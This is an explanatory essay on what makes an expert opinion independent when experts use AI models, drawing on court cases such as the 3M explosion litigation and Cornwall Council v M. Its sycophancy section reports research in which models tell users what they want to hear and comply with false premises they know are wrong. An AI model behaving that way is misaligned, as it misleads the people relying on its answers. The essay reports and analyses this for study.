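# Independent expert opinion when experts use AI models

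## Four meanings of an independent opinion

An independent expert opinion is a specialist's judgment on a question that someone else, such as a judge, an editor or a patient, has to decide. That person usually cannot fully check the specialist's reasoning, so they take independence as one sign that the opinion deserves trust.

In a civil dispute in England, each side may bring its own expert, and the judge compares the two reports. Journals rely on peer review, in which an editor sends a submitted paper to other specialists before deciding whether to publish it. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), counts "unbiased, independent, critical assessment" as an intrinsic part of all scholarly work. Springer's *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance* usually calls for at least two independent reviewers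 per paper. The editor can reject a paper over a concern raised by only one of them, so it matters a good deal whether the second reviewer would have seen what the first one missed.

In medicine, *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) defines a second opinion as independent guidance that a patient seeks from another physician in the same specialty. In the cancer studies it reviews, second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in as many as 69% of cases, though some studies found far fewer changes. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* reports that earlier studies in that field found a new diagnosis for only about one patient in ten.

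All these people seek another view when they already have one. This is worth the trouble only if the second view could have differed from the first, and sometimes it could not, or the difference could not be stated openly. Jahanzeb cites interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, who described keeping quiet about minor disagreements with the first doctor to protect relations with colleagues who refer patients. In such cases the second doctor forms their own opinion, but the patient hears a softened version of it.

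The word "independent" already had several meanings before experts had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses, surveyed 525 experts in the UK for its *Expert Witness Survey 2025* (2025). In September 2025, 20% of them had used AI in the role, up from 9.31% a year before. Most used it to find and summarise information or to tidy their prose, and one used ChatGPT as a "debating board" for challenging the expert's own opinions. If a solicitor insisted on supplying a draft report written by AI, 86% would refuse the case, some of them because it would conflict with an expert's duty to be independent. They could be objecting because the draft comes from the client's lawyer or because a machine wrote it, and these objections involve different kinds of independence.

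Judges also conflate these meanings. In November 2026 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, told a conference of expert witnesses that AI had not changed their obligation of independence. She then named as the key risk the "erosion of independent judgment" and "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent" (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). In court, an obligation of independence has mostly meant not taking the client's side, but an expert's judgment can erode for reasons that have nothing to do with the client.

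### Two experts and the price of oil

One dispute is enough to distinguish the four meanings. It comes, with some additions, from Balisagar's *The Damages Expert's New Blind Spot?* (2026), an essay on experts who estimate commercial losses.

Two companies have a ten-year oil and gas supply agreement, and one of them ends it in breach. To set the damages, the tribunal needs to know the price at which the contracted volumes would have sold over the ten years. If the contract covered 20 million barrels a year (an invented figure), or 200 million in total, raising the assumed price by two dollars a barrel would add 400 million dollars to the claim before discounting for time. The claimant therefore wants a high price and the respondent a low one.

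Balisagar asked a language model about the long-run price. The first answer was competent. It separated market prices for future delivery, which help only with the nearer years, from longer forecasts by bodies such as the International Energy Agency and the US Energy Information Administration, and it noted that the energy transition was a complication. The model gave the weaknesses of those forecasts only when Balisagar asked for them in a second prompt. They included the International Energy Agency's poor record of predicting how fast renewable power would spread, and the forecasters' use of overlapping data and assumptions. A third prompt, about forecasters who had beaten the consensus, produced noticeably less. A fourth produced other methods of handling an uncertain price. To write each further prompt, Balisagar had to know already that there was something to ask about.

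Now suppose an expert on each side asks the same model and insists on one number, and both get 74 dollars a barrel. The claimant's expert copies 74 into the report without checking it. The respondent's expert confirms that the forecasts the model listed exist and roughly support the number, works through the argument, and also adopts 74. Neither expert involves the client. The price averages 70 dollars over the following decade, so both reports overstate the loss by about 800 million dollars.

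Whether these two gave independent opinions depends on which of four things one means.

*Independence from the party* means that the opinion would be the same whichever side had hired the expert. The legal duty of an expert witness mainly protects this kind of independence. An opinion is the expert's *own opinion* if the expert formed the view, or examined and adopted it, and can give the reasons for it. *Autonomous judgment* means that the expert uses their own competence to decide, and could notice and reject a wrong suggestion. *Independence of error* means that, given the true answer, one expert's error does not make another expert's error more likely.

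| Meaning | Question to put to the expert | Influence it guards against | How the two experts fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the party | Would you have given the other side the same opinion? | The fee, and loyalty to whoever pays it | Both pass |
| Own opinion | Did you form this view, or examine and adopt it, and can you give the reasons? | Words and figures that someone or something else supplied | The claimant's expert fails; the respondent's passes |
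| Autonomous judgment | Did your own competence decide, and could you have caught a wrong suggestion? | Deference to a confident answer | The claimant's expert fails; the respondent's could catch a bad source but not a missing one |
| Independence of error | Given the true price, does the other expert's being wrong make it likelier that you are wrong? | Sources, training and tools that the experts share | The pair fails, with one wrong number in two reports |

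The discussion below covers the four meanings in this order, then the two institutions that rely on them, courts with opposing experts and journals with peer review.

### How the meanings come apart

The respondent's expert agreed to 74, which cost the client about 800 million dollars and is strong evidence of independence from the party. The claimant's expert was independent in this sense too, since they would have copied the number for either side. But a barrister could easily embarrass the claimant's expert by asking why the number was 74 and not 65. Something similar has already happened in an English family court. So reports that in *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker acting as an expert witness used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to generate a parenting assessment and other reports. The judge decided that the AI had influenced a significant part of the work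 and could not give the evidence much weight, a conclusion that would stand even if the social worker had favoured nobody.

An opinion can also be the expert's own and still favour the client. An economist may build the price forecast by hand, believe in it, and be able to defend every step, yet settle each close call slightly in the client's favour without noticing. The forecast would have been lower if the respondent had been paying. A model can add to this bias. Balisagar cites an experiment by Lou and Sun (2024) in which a figure planted in the prompt shifted a model's output towards it, and telling the model to ignore the figure did not remove the effect. An expert who includes the client's preferred price in a prompt may get back a similar figure that looks like outside support.

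Holding one's own opinion and judging autonomously are harder to tell apart, and in ordinary work they mostly go together. The respondent's expert shows how they can differ. If asked to justify 74 dollars, this expert would give a respectable, sincere answer with sources, but the sources would be the ones on the model's list. If the model had left out a serious body of work that pointed to 60 dollars, the expert's checking would not have revealed it, because the checking began from the model's answer. The expert examined the view and adopted it, but could not have rejected it on the basis of the omitted work. An expert who knew enough to ask Balisagar's second question might have done so.

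In the reverse case, a trader with thirty years in the oil market feels that the suggested 74 is too high and settles on 70, but can say only that 74 looked wrong. The trader's competence caught the wrong suggestion. The 70 is still not the trader's own opinion in the sense used here, because the trader cannot give reasons for it, and a tribunal would have trouble using it.

Independence of error differs from the other three meanings because it can only be judged by comparing experts, so no expert can have it alone. Two experts can each behave impeccably and still lack it. Suppose neither uses a language model, and each works alone for a month, owes nothing to the client, and can explain and defend everything in the opinion. But both start from the same published forecasts, which themselves share data and assumptions about economic growth. If those forecasts are four dollars too high, both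 experts' estimates probably will be too. This was possible long before AI. Balisagar worries that language models make it common, and that a tribunal may then take the agreement of two experts as evidence that the price is right.

Experts can also have independence of error and very little else. Two experts who each picked a price at random would make unrelated errors and be independent of their clients, but neither would be worth listening to. Independence of error is valuable when the experts are usually close to right.

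### What a language model is, and why two of them may agree

So far both experts have used the same model. One could instead use a product from OpenAI and the other a product from Google. Whether this restores the independence of their errors depends on how companies make these systems.

A language model is a program that extends the text a user has typed, using patterns it has learned from a very large amount of earlier text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build one in stages. They first collect examples from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple connected units, and whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to improve it slightly. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model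 that contains a broad range of information. Post-training then refines the base model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they dislike, and partly by rewarding correct answers on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics. The model's answer to a question about oil prices therefore reflects both what people have published about them and what sort of answer its developers rewarded.

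Both stages give different companies' models reasons to resemble one another. Much of the web text that companies train on comes through Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone may download. Common Crawl quotes a 2024 Mozilla Foundation count, which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of its data. Newer models are harder to check. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, examines the training data summaries that companies now publish under EU rules and finds that most providers name Common Crawl but do not state which version they used. The training data certainly overlaps, but by an unknown amount. In post-training, companies that reward similar qualities, such as clear, cautious and helpful answers, may well end up with models that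 have similar habits, and some models also learn from text that other models wrote.

Researchers disagree about how similar different models' answers are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to models from many companies and scored how close the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Two models from different companies, asked to advertise a phone case, produced some of the same phrases word for word. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination with machine-written text as possible causes, but say they cannot tell because the companies keep the details private. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that any two answers to the same request will look alike on such a score. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas passed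 the 0.8 threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* had treated as convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the effect is smaller than first reported but does not disappear. Experts who use different products may still get somewhat more varied answers. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which covers 23 models and 13 languages, answers from one model asked repeatedly had a similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models.

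Estimating the price of oil is very different from writing slogans for phone cases, though, and similar wording does no harm to a tribunal if the underlying numbers are right. Forecasting is a closer comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. On a scale from 0 (no tendency to go wrong on the same questions) to 1 (always going wrong on the same questions), the three averaged 0.77, while human forecasters typically score between 0.1 and 0.3. Given those figures, a rival company's model would probably also have given the respondent's expert an oil price that was too high.

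## Independence from the party who pays

Each side in a lawsuit usually chooses, instructs and pays its own expert, and an expert whose opinions disappoint clients may get less work. Judges developed the legal duty of independence to keep this pressure from changing an expert's opinion. The duty is not aimed at shared errors, so two experts who rely on the same wrong oil price can both meet it.

### The duty in England and Canada

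The best-known English statement of an expert's duty of independence comes from a medical case, *Whitehouse v Jordan* (1981). A boy had suffered brain damage at birth, and his lawyers argued that the doctor had pulled too long and too hard with forceps. Two professors wrote a joint report supporting the claim after long conferences with the boy's counsel, who then settled its wording. In the House of Lords, then the highest court, Lord Wilberforce accepted that experts and lawyers may consult each other to some extent, but said that expert evidence should be, and should be seen to be, "the independent product of the expert, uninfluenced as to form or content" by the demands of the lawsuit. He added that evidence that fell short of this was likely to be both wrong and self-defeating.

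Mr Justice Cresswell expanded the duty into a list in *The Ikarian Reefer* (1993), a dispute over whether a ship's owners had arranged its grounding and a fire on board to collect the insurance. He believed some of the experts had misunderstood their role and made the trial longer. Under his list, an expert must give the court an objective opinion within their own field and never act as an advocate. They must state the facts and assumptions behind the opinion and not omit material facts that could detract from it. They must say when a question falls outside their expertise, or when they have too little data for more than a provisional view. If they change their mind after the sides have exchanged reports, they must tell the other side without delay. The other side must also receive any photographs, plans and calculations that the report refers to.

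Much of this list now appears in Practice Direction 35, which supplements the procedural rules on experts in English civil courts. Under the rules themselves, the expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays them. Under guidance from the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, a useful test of independence is whether the expert would express the same opinion if another party had given them the same instructions.

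The Supreme Court of Canada adopted almost the same check in *White Burgess Langille Inman v Abbott and Haliburton Co* (2015). Shareholders had sued their companies' former auditors after a different accounting firm found problems in the accounts. They hired a partner in that firm as their expert. The auditors objected that she could not be independent because she might be sued herself if the criticisms proved wrong.

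The court admitted the evidence. Mr Justice Cromwell, writing for all the judges, distinguished three ideas that earlier cases had conflated. An opinion is impartial if it reflects an objective assessment of the questions. It is independent if it reflects the expert's own judgment, uninfluenced by who retained the expert or how the case turns out. It is unbiased if it does not unfairly favour one party's position. Cromwell's "acid test" is whether the opinion would stay the same regardless of which party had retained the expert. An opinion does not fail this test merely because one side paid for it. A judge should exclude an expert at the outset only if that expert is unable or unwilling to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence, which Cromwell expected to be rare. Smaller doubts can still count later, when the judge weighs the benefits of admitting the evidence against the risks,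 or decides how much of it to believe.

Judges applying the acid test have to imagine what an expert would have said if the other side had hired them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether the hiring side matters in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard measures of risk, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores. The groups differed by up to 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect for an experiment of this kind. None of the experts used a language model, and the measures had scoring rules that should have limited bias.

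### Reliability and cross-examination in the United States

American federal courts put less weight on an expert's loyalty and more on the expert's method. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made the trial judge the gatekeeper. The judge may consider whether the method can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, and whether the field accepts it.

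Rule 702 does not require that an expert would have given the other side the same opinion, but partisanship matters indirectly. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court, the judges gave weight to whether the scientists had formed their opinions through ordinary research or in order to testify. Otherwise, American courts mostly leave bias to the opposing lawyer, who can question experts in front of the jury about their fees, past clients and evidence that contradicts their opinion.

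Courts have treated experts' use of AI in much the same way. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, warn that invented references or faulty calculations can lead to anything from a mild admonishment to exclusion of the expert's whole opinion. Cooper, Harmon and Donato report in *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* that a federal court in New York allowed an expert's use of ChatGPT to confirm an alternative design in a product liability case. In both situations the worry is that the content might be wrong, regardless of who is paying.

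### An expert who copies a neutral answer

Suppose that the claimant's expert in the oil dispute, who copied the model's figure of 74 dollars without checking it, used a prompt that mentioned neither company. The same prompt would have worked equally well for the respondent, so the opinion passes the Canadian test. It also passes the English version, in which the same instructions come from another party, even though the expert contributed almost nothing to the opinion.

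The acid test varies only the client, so it cannot detect the influence of software that an expert would have relied on for either side. Lord Wilberforce's "product of the expert" and Cromwell's "independent judgment" could fairly be read, on their own, as asking for more than the test does, since a copied number is neither. But the influences the judges went on to exclude were the demands of litigation, the identity of the client and the outcome of the case.

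Lawyers who apply the existing English duties to AI tend to read them narrowly. *AI - the expectations for expert witnesses*, a 2025 article by the law firm Kennedys, concludes that experts must check that information from AI, like information from any other source, is accurate. A court that objects to experts copying AI output, even when it is accurate, needs a rule about authorship. The Australian Federal Court has such a rule, described in Bacina's *Show Your Work*, which requires a report to contain the expert's own opinion and reasoning.

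Passing the acid test is also harder than it looks, because a neutral prompt takes some care to write. An expert may upload the letter of instruction, the client's statement of its case and a folder of documents that the client's lawyers selected, then ask what appears to be an even-handed question. This material indicates which side is paying, and the model's answer may depend on that. The expert can run the test directly by giving the model the same material with the hiring party changed and comparing the answers, whereas judges can only imagine doing this with a human expert. Because a model's answers vary by chance, the expert would have to repeat the comparison several times. A recurring difference would be good evidence that the client had affected the opinion, though matching answers could still be wrong.

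### The 3M expert

In a lawsuit over an explosion in Houston, by contrast, an expert's prompts named the client and the desired conclusion. In January 2020, propylene gas leaked from a hose at the Watson Grinding factory and exploded when a worker turned on a light. The blast killed three people and damaged or destroyed hundreds of homes. The plant's gas alarm had failed to warn anyone. Victims sued the manufacturer 3M, which was responsible for inspecting the detection system, and 3M blamed Watson Grinding.

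3M hired an engineer to write an independent report. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), the engineer charged $475 an hour and $90,000 in total for 30 pages. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page "citation overlay" that appeared to be machine-written. The two sides paused a deposition, a session of sworn questioning before trial, for three hours while the engineer gathered 350 pages of ChatGPT logs.

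Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reported the prompts from court transcripts, deposition documents and other records that the parties had exchanged. The engineer asked ChatGPT to write an outstanding report in defence of 3M's standard of care, and told it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault" for the disaster. The same prompt asked ChatGPT to explain why the engineer's background was well suited to giving this opinion (Irish Legal News, *Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*). In another exchange, the engineer uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

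3M tried to disqualify its own expert, an engineer, after the logs were disclosed. The plaintiffs then, unusually, called the engineer as a witness themselves. Under their questioning, the engineer admitted that ChatGPT had created most of the report, but stood by the credentials in it. Will Moye, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said afterwards that "ChatGPT was the expert in the case". CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* gives the plaintiffs' estimate of ChatGPT's share of the report as more than 80%, while Bacina gives roughly 90%.

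On 10 August 2026 the jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 plaintiffs, ABC13 Houston reported the next day in *Jury awards Watson Grinding explosion survivors more than $61 million* (2026). The jury found 3M to be 30% responsible for the explosion, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), an announcement by Arnold & Itkin, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

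The prompts may not explain this verdict, since other juries that heard claims about the same explosion disagreed widely. In November 2025 a jury put 3M's share at 49%, as The Texas Lawbook reported, and awarded 118 million dollars. In May 2026 another jury found 3M not liable to a group of business and property owners, as Martínez reported in *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion* (2026). The August figure of 30% lies between the two. The plaintiffs' lawyers attributed their win to 3M's failure to inspect the alarm system properly. Arnold & Itkin said that nobody had ever wired the gas sensors into the factory's control system correctly, and that service visits in 2017, 2018 and 2019 did not fix this. A jury could have found against 3M on that evidence whatever it thought of the engineer.

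The May verdict also means that 0% was not an absurd conclusion. An honest engineer could have reached it and then asked a model to help write it up. The logs fit badly with that account, since someone who had already analysed the alarm system would not normally need to ask what the equipment in a picture was. More importantly, the prompt specified the conclusion. If the plaintiffs had hired the same engineer and he had worked in the same way, he would presumably have asked for a high percentage, so the report fails the acid test even though a jury had agreed with its conclusion.

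The 2013 experiment suggests that experts wrote partisan reports long before ChatGPT, so the engineer could have written one by hand. ChatGPT made this breach of independence easier by producing fluent text about equipment that the engineer apparently did not recognise. It also kept a record of what the engineer had wanted, so the breach was far easier to prove than if the engineer had worked from memory and a few conversations with lawyers. American courts have begun to require experts to hand over such records. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that these include prompts used only to select documents.

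### Sycophancy

Most partisan influence will be less obvious than an order to find the client blameless. An expert might mention in passing that they are acting for 3M, or ask whether it is fair to say the maintenance was adequate. The model may then lean towards the view suggested by the prompt, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*.

Sycophancy probably comes in part from training in which developers reward outputs that people prefer, since people often like to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that human raters sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, as did the automated scoring systems that developers train on such ratings.

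Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, measured how often models went along with a false premise they had the knowledge to reject. They chose drugs whose brand and generic names five models could match reliably, then sent requests that made sense only if the two names meant different drugs. One request stated that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen, which is the same medicine. The GPT models in the study complied every time. Even the most resistant model, a version of Meta's Llama, complied with 42% of the requests.

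Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the remedy that worked in the study is of more lasting interest. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the relevant facts first, the GPT models rejected the request and gave the right reason 94% of the time. The models already had the knowledge, but whether they used it depended on the wording of the request. Ott, in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work*, is less hopeful, warning that lawyers testing their own arguments cannot simply prompt the tendency away. In litigation, an expert who wants to please the client also has no reason to invite a refusal.

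A conscientious expert can make good use of the same responsiveness. Under the *Ikarian Reefer* duties, experts must consider facts that detract from their opinion, and a model will usually supply such facts if asked to argue against the client. Balisagar used a second prompt to get the weaknesses of the oil forecasts. The expert still has to think to ask, and has to check the results, since a sycophantic model may exaggerate the case against the client too.

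### One model and two partisans

Sycophancy can push experts' opinions apart when they share a model, though people who worry about sharing usually expect opinions to converge. In the oil dispute, the claimant's expert might ask for reasons to expect a high price over the next ten years, while the respondent's expert asks the same model for reasons to expect a low one. Each gets a fluent argument backed by real sources, and the two reports end up further apart than if both had asked neutrally.

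The shared error remains when each expert asks the model a question that favours their own client. Suppose the true price is *T* and a neutral question gets the answer *T + b*, where *b* is an error built into the model. Suppose also that a partisan question moves the answer by *s* towards the client. The claimant's expert then reports *T + b + s*, and the respondent's expert reports *T + b − s*. Their reports differ by *2s*, and the midpoint is still *T + b*.

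Suppose the true price is 70 dollars a barrel, the AI model that both experts use overestimates it by 4 dollars, and each expert's figure is shifted a further 6 dollars in favor of the party who pays. The experts then report 80 and 68 dollars. Over 200 million barrels they disagree by 2.4 billion dollars, which makes them look independent. A tribunal that splits the difference arrives at 74 dollars, the same price both experts would have reported if they had copied a neutral answer from the model, and awards about 800 million dollars too much.

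In practice the two pushes will rarely be equal, and a tribunal may have good reasons to prefer one report rather than split the difference. Cross-examination can also reduce *s*, because a lawyer who has the prompts can show the tribunal how each expert slanted the question. It does much less to reduce *b*, because neither side's lawyer has an obvious reason to look for an error that their own expert also made, and the difference between the two reports makes such an error harder to suspect.

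## When an opinion counts as the expert's own

An expert who copies an oil price from a language model can favour neither side and still have no opinion of their own. Judges faced this problem long before chatbots, because lawyers have often written reports for experts to sign. The judges' decisions about those reports are a good guide to how they now treat experts' use of AI.

### Reports written by lawyers

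In American federal courts, an expert whom a party hires must normally provide a written report "prepared and signed by the witness". Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, *Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, the report must set out every opinion the expert will give, the reasons for each one, and the facts or data the expert considered. An expert can "prepare" a report with a lawyer's help. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 allowed this in its notes, which mention car mechanics as experts who may need help with the writing.

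*When Attorneys Ghostwrite Experts' Reports* (Hoenig, 2010) describes how courts have decided when a lawyer's help goes too far. In *Hoskins v Gunn Trucking* (2009), a woman sued over injuries from her third accident. Her doctor, who had never testified before, explained her opinions to the woman's lawyer, who then wrote the report and invited corrections. The doctor fixed the grammar, put some phrases into medical language, added a passage about an earlier operation and signed the report, leaving most of the lawyer's text unchanged. A federal court in Indiana accepted the report because what mattered was "whose opinions and analysis the report contains", not who wrote it. The court also let the defendants question the doctor under oath about how the report was prepared, and said they could object again if the opinions turned out to be the lawyer's.

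In *Bekaert v City of Dyersburg* (2009), lawyers wrote the whole report and the expert only reviewed and signed it. He could not identify any part as his own, and a federal court in Tennessee excluded his testimony. In a Michigan case about life insurance premiums, a federal court found a breach of Rule 26 after comparing substantially similar reports that the same lawyer had drafted for different experts in unrelated cases. If two experts both used a chatbot, matching passages in their reports would raise the same suspicion that the opinions were not their own, although a model usually words its answer differently each time.

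The doctor in *Hoskins* had an opinion before the lawyer wrote anything, while the expert in *Bekaert* received the opinion and the report together. The case is harder when an expert starts from a lawyer's argument, thinks it through and comes to agree with it. A federal court in Kansas allowed for this in *Marek v Moore* (1997), where it said that lawyers may suggest changes to a report if the expert has "freely authorized and adopted" them, and has not given in to pressure or tried to please. Hoenig argues that real adoption requires some independent professional judgment, without which the expert is only a "conduit" for the lawyer. Few experts will admit to having been a conduit, so the other side has to rely on indirect evidence, such as successive versions of the report and how well the expert answers questions about it.

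Rule 26 now shields much of that evidence from discovery by protecting drafts in any form and most communications between the expert and the lawyer. The other side can still discover the expert's pay, the facts the lawyer supplied and the expert considered, and any assumptions the lawyer provided and the expert relied on. A conversation with a chatbot is not a communication with a lawyer, so the protection for those communications does not obviously cover it, and some courts have ordered experts to hand over their prompts. An expert could argue that a chatbot's text is a protected draft. If that argument fails, the other side will often find it easier to discover what a chatbot contributed to a report than what the lawyer did.

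### Speaking for another specialist

Experts also rely on other experts, and the law mostly allows it. Under Rule 703 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may base an opinion on otherwise inadmissible material if experts in the field reasonably rely on that kind of material. The notes to the rule give the example of a doctor who is not a radiologist but uses an X-ray to make a diagnosis.

A dispute over polluted drinking water tested the limits of this permission. In 1981, officials in Elkhart, Indiana, found industrial solvents in wells that supplied the city. Dura Automotive, which faced part of the clean-up bill, wanted another company, CTS, to share it. CTS had a plastics plant 3,000 feet west of the wells. Solvents from the plant could have reached the wells only if the plant was within their late-1970s "capture zone", the area from which groundwater flowed towards them. Dura's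 only expert, the hydrogeologist Nicholas Valkenburg, said that it was. But he admitted that he was not an expert in mathematical models of groundwater. Colleagues at his consulting firm had done the modelling with two computer programs.

The trial judge excluded Valkenburg's testimony, and Dura lost. Posner (2002), writing for a divided appeals court in *Dura Automotive Systems of Indiana, Inc. v. CTS Corporation*, upheld the decision. He accepted that experts use assistants and often depend on knowledge they do not share. This becomes a problem when the other person's judgment is itself in dispute. A scientist, he wrote, may not be "the mouthpiece of a scientist in a different specialty". In his example, a chest surgeon can testify that a patient's cancer was too advanced for surgery when doctors found it, but would be "just parroting" a radiologist's opinion by adding that a radiologist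 should have spotted it earlier.

Valkenburg's colleagues defended their work by telling the court that building a groundwater model required sound technical judgment and repeated adjustment, but this damaged his case. Posner replied that Dura had hired the firm to produce favourable evidence, so the firm could be expected to use any room for judgment in Dura's favour. The people who had exercised that judgment were not testifying, and Valkenburg could not defend it for them.

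Judge Diane Wood dissented, and her reading of the facts is at least as persuasive as his. Valkenburg had told the modellers what to assume. For instance, he raised the wells' pumping rate from the government's figure of five million gallons a day to six million. When the modellers ran the same programs with the government's figures, the plant fell outside the zone. The result therefore seemed to depend on Valkenburg's choices as a hydrogeologist, which he could explain, and CTS had offered no expert to say that the programs were unsuitable. Wood compared the programs to legal search engines, which lawyers use competently without knowing how they were programmed. She also feared that every expert would have to bring along the experts they had relied on, in an endless chain. Four judges, including Wood, voted for the full court to rehear the case, which was not enough.

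Both judges accepted the example of the surgeon, though, so their disagreement was about which side of the line Valkenburg fell on. An expert's use of a language model can fall on either side, depending on the task. If an economist uses a model to find published oil forecasts and then reads them, the model resembles Wood's search engine. If an accountant with no knowledge of energy markets asks for a ten-year oil price and puts it in a report, the accountant is a mouthpiece, however carefully they read the answer. Dura could have named the modellers as witnesses in time, and CTS could then have questioned them about their choices. A lawyer can't question a chatbot in the same way, because if asked why it gave 74 dollars, it will produce new text that need not describe how it produced the first answer.

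The claimant's expert in the oil dispute has the right expertise but did not use it. Posner's rule does not cover this problem, which is closer to the one in *Bekaert*.

### Experts who used AI

*Matter of Weber* (2024) is a case from a New York Surrogate's Court, which handles wills and trusts. Whittaker explains in *Garbage in, garbage out* that a man accused the trustee of keeping his late father's property in the Bahamas when she should have sold it. His expert, who had calculated the loss, revealed while testifying that he had used Microsoft's Copilot. Mosby, in a case note for the Expert Witness Institute, writes that the expert had used it to cross-check his figures but could not recall his prompts, say which sources Copilot had relied on, or explain how it produced its answers.

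The court rejected the valuation as unreliable and speculative, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*. The expert had also failed to address fund fees and tax, so the court might well have rejected it even if he had not used Copilot. The court also held that lawyers must disclose when their evidence comes from AI, and that a judge should then hold a hearing on whether the relevant field generally accepts the method, under the *Frye* standard used in New York.

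In *Ferlito v Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a New York product liability case, a federal court refused to exclude evidence from an expert who had used ChatGPT to confirm an alternative design. The expert had relied on decades of experience to write the report and used ChatGPT only afterwards.

Both experts said they had used a model as a check, but the results differed, partly because the courts applied different rules and *Weber* had other weaknesses. The *Ferlito* expert also had a finished report with reasons that did not mention ChatGPT, so the opinion and its grounds would remain without the chatbot. In *Weber*, the court already doubted the calculations, and the expert could not show what the check involved.

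It is less clear that checking an opinion this way improves it. A check is useful only if it could reveal a problem and the expert would then reconsider. A sycophantic model will often confirm a wrong design as readily as a right one, especially if the prompt says the design is the expert's own. The court in *Ferlito* was right to treat the evidence as the expert's opinion, but ChatGPT's agreement probably should not have made anyone much more confident in it.

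*Kohls v Ellison* (January 2025) concerned a Minnesota law against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) intended to harm political candidates or influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration about the dangers of AI from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, who had drafted it with a language model's help. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and named the wrong source for a third. The federal court declined to consider it when deciding whether to suspend the law, because the errors had destroyed the court's confidence in Hancock as a witness. The court did not blame him for using AI in research.

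Invented references are weak evidence about who formed an opinion. A professor who has studied deception for years may well have believed everything in the declaration, and a careless assistant could have introduced the same mistakes. The problem is clearer in *Concord Music Group v Anthropic* (2025), a copyright case in which a model garbled a citation while formatting it. The article was real, and the correct link appeared elsewhere, but the court still struck out the paragraph and trusted the rest of that declaration less. Both courts penalized carelessness, which only partly bears on whether an opinion is the expert's own. An expert who has never opened an article cannot have examined the support it gives, so that part of the argument is not yet the expert's own, even if the conclusion is. Mosby (2026), in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, warns experts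 not to assume that they will spot errors by eye just because they know the subject.

In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), there was direct evidence that the expert, an independent social worker, had not read her own reports closely. The family court in Truro had to decide on the care of three children after finding that their parents had subjected two of them and an older sibling to extensive physical abuse. The father wanted relatives in another country to look after the children. The expert wrote five assessments of the parents and of possible carers in the family. Courts usually give an independent social worker's conclusions more weight than those of the council's own social workers.

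According to The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026), the first assessment did not mention AI. In the second, the social worker said in answer to questions that she had made limited use of Copilot, that it had played no part in her professional analysis, and that she had reviewed the reports and took full responsibility for them. But later reports contained Copilot comments that she had failed to delete. One comment recommended a version as "about half the length" and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Another praised some wording for keeping the tone balanced.

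The judge had no real objection to Copilot transcribing conversations or correcting grammar. But he noted that experts in family cases must account for any third party's contribution to their reports, and that this could include AI. He gave her evidence little weight.

These leftover comments do not prove that Copilot formed the social worker's opinions. She had met the families, and she may have made up her mind during the visits and used Copilot only to shorten her writing. But the comments contradict her statement that she had reviewed the reports. They also include advice on how the argument would stand up in court, which goes well beyond correcting spelling. Because the judge could not rely on her account of the process, he had no good way to separate her analysis from Copilot's. Experts who use AI heavily take this risk even when their opinions are entirely their own.

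### A working test

The decisions about lawyers and about AI suggest that a judge who doubts a report can ask who formed the view, in what order things happened, and whether the expert can explain the view. The last two questions matter because they help answer the first.

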